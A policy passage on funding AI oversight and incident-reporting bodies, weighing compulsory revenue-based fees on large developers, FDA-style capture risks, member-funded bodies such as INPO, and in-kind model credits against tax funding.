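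Under the Great American AI Act draft, the centre could charge fees to licensed auditors and developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fees could not exceed its costs, and it could spend them without another vote in Congress. If five companies shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue but 4% for one just above the threshold, so a fee based on revenue would be fairer than a flat one.

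Fees make an agency depend on the companies that pay them. The FDA negotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years and in return commits to targets for how quickly it reviews new medicines. Critics have long worried that this makes the agency too eager to please the industry. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting the fee formula itself and giving the payers no say in how the money is spent. It should also avoid a fee that rises with the number of incidents reported, because companies could then save money by reporting less.

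Voluntary funding from companies is the riskiest kind for a body that judges them. The nuclear industry pays for INPO, its own inspection body, and SAFE would be built around its members. Both arrangements can work for sharing lessons, since the members want them. They are much less suitable for deciding whether a member is at fault, because a member that disliked the decision could leave and stop paying.

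Help in kind can create the same dependence. HM Treasury says a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The laboratory will not test the companies' models, so the conflict is limited. The conflict would be greater if UK AISI relied on similar gifts for its everyday work. Free access to a model for testing is reasonable, because taxpayers have no good reason to pay a developer for permission to look for faults in its product.

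Compulsory fees are the best way to fund testing of frontier models and investigations of their failures, since a few companies create the costs and can easily afford them. Taxes are a better way to fund a wider reporting system. Its reports would come from nurses, small clinics and members of the public, and many would concern products whose makers are too small to pay much or, with open models, can't be found.
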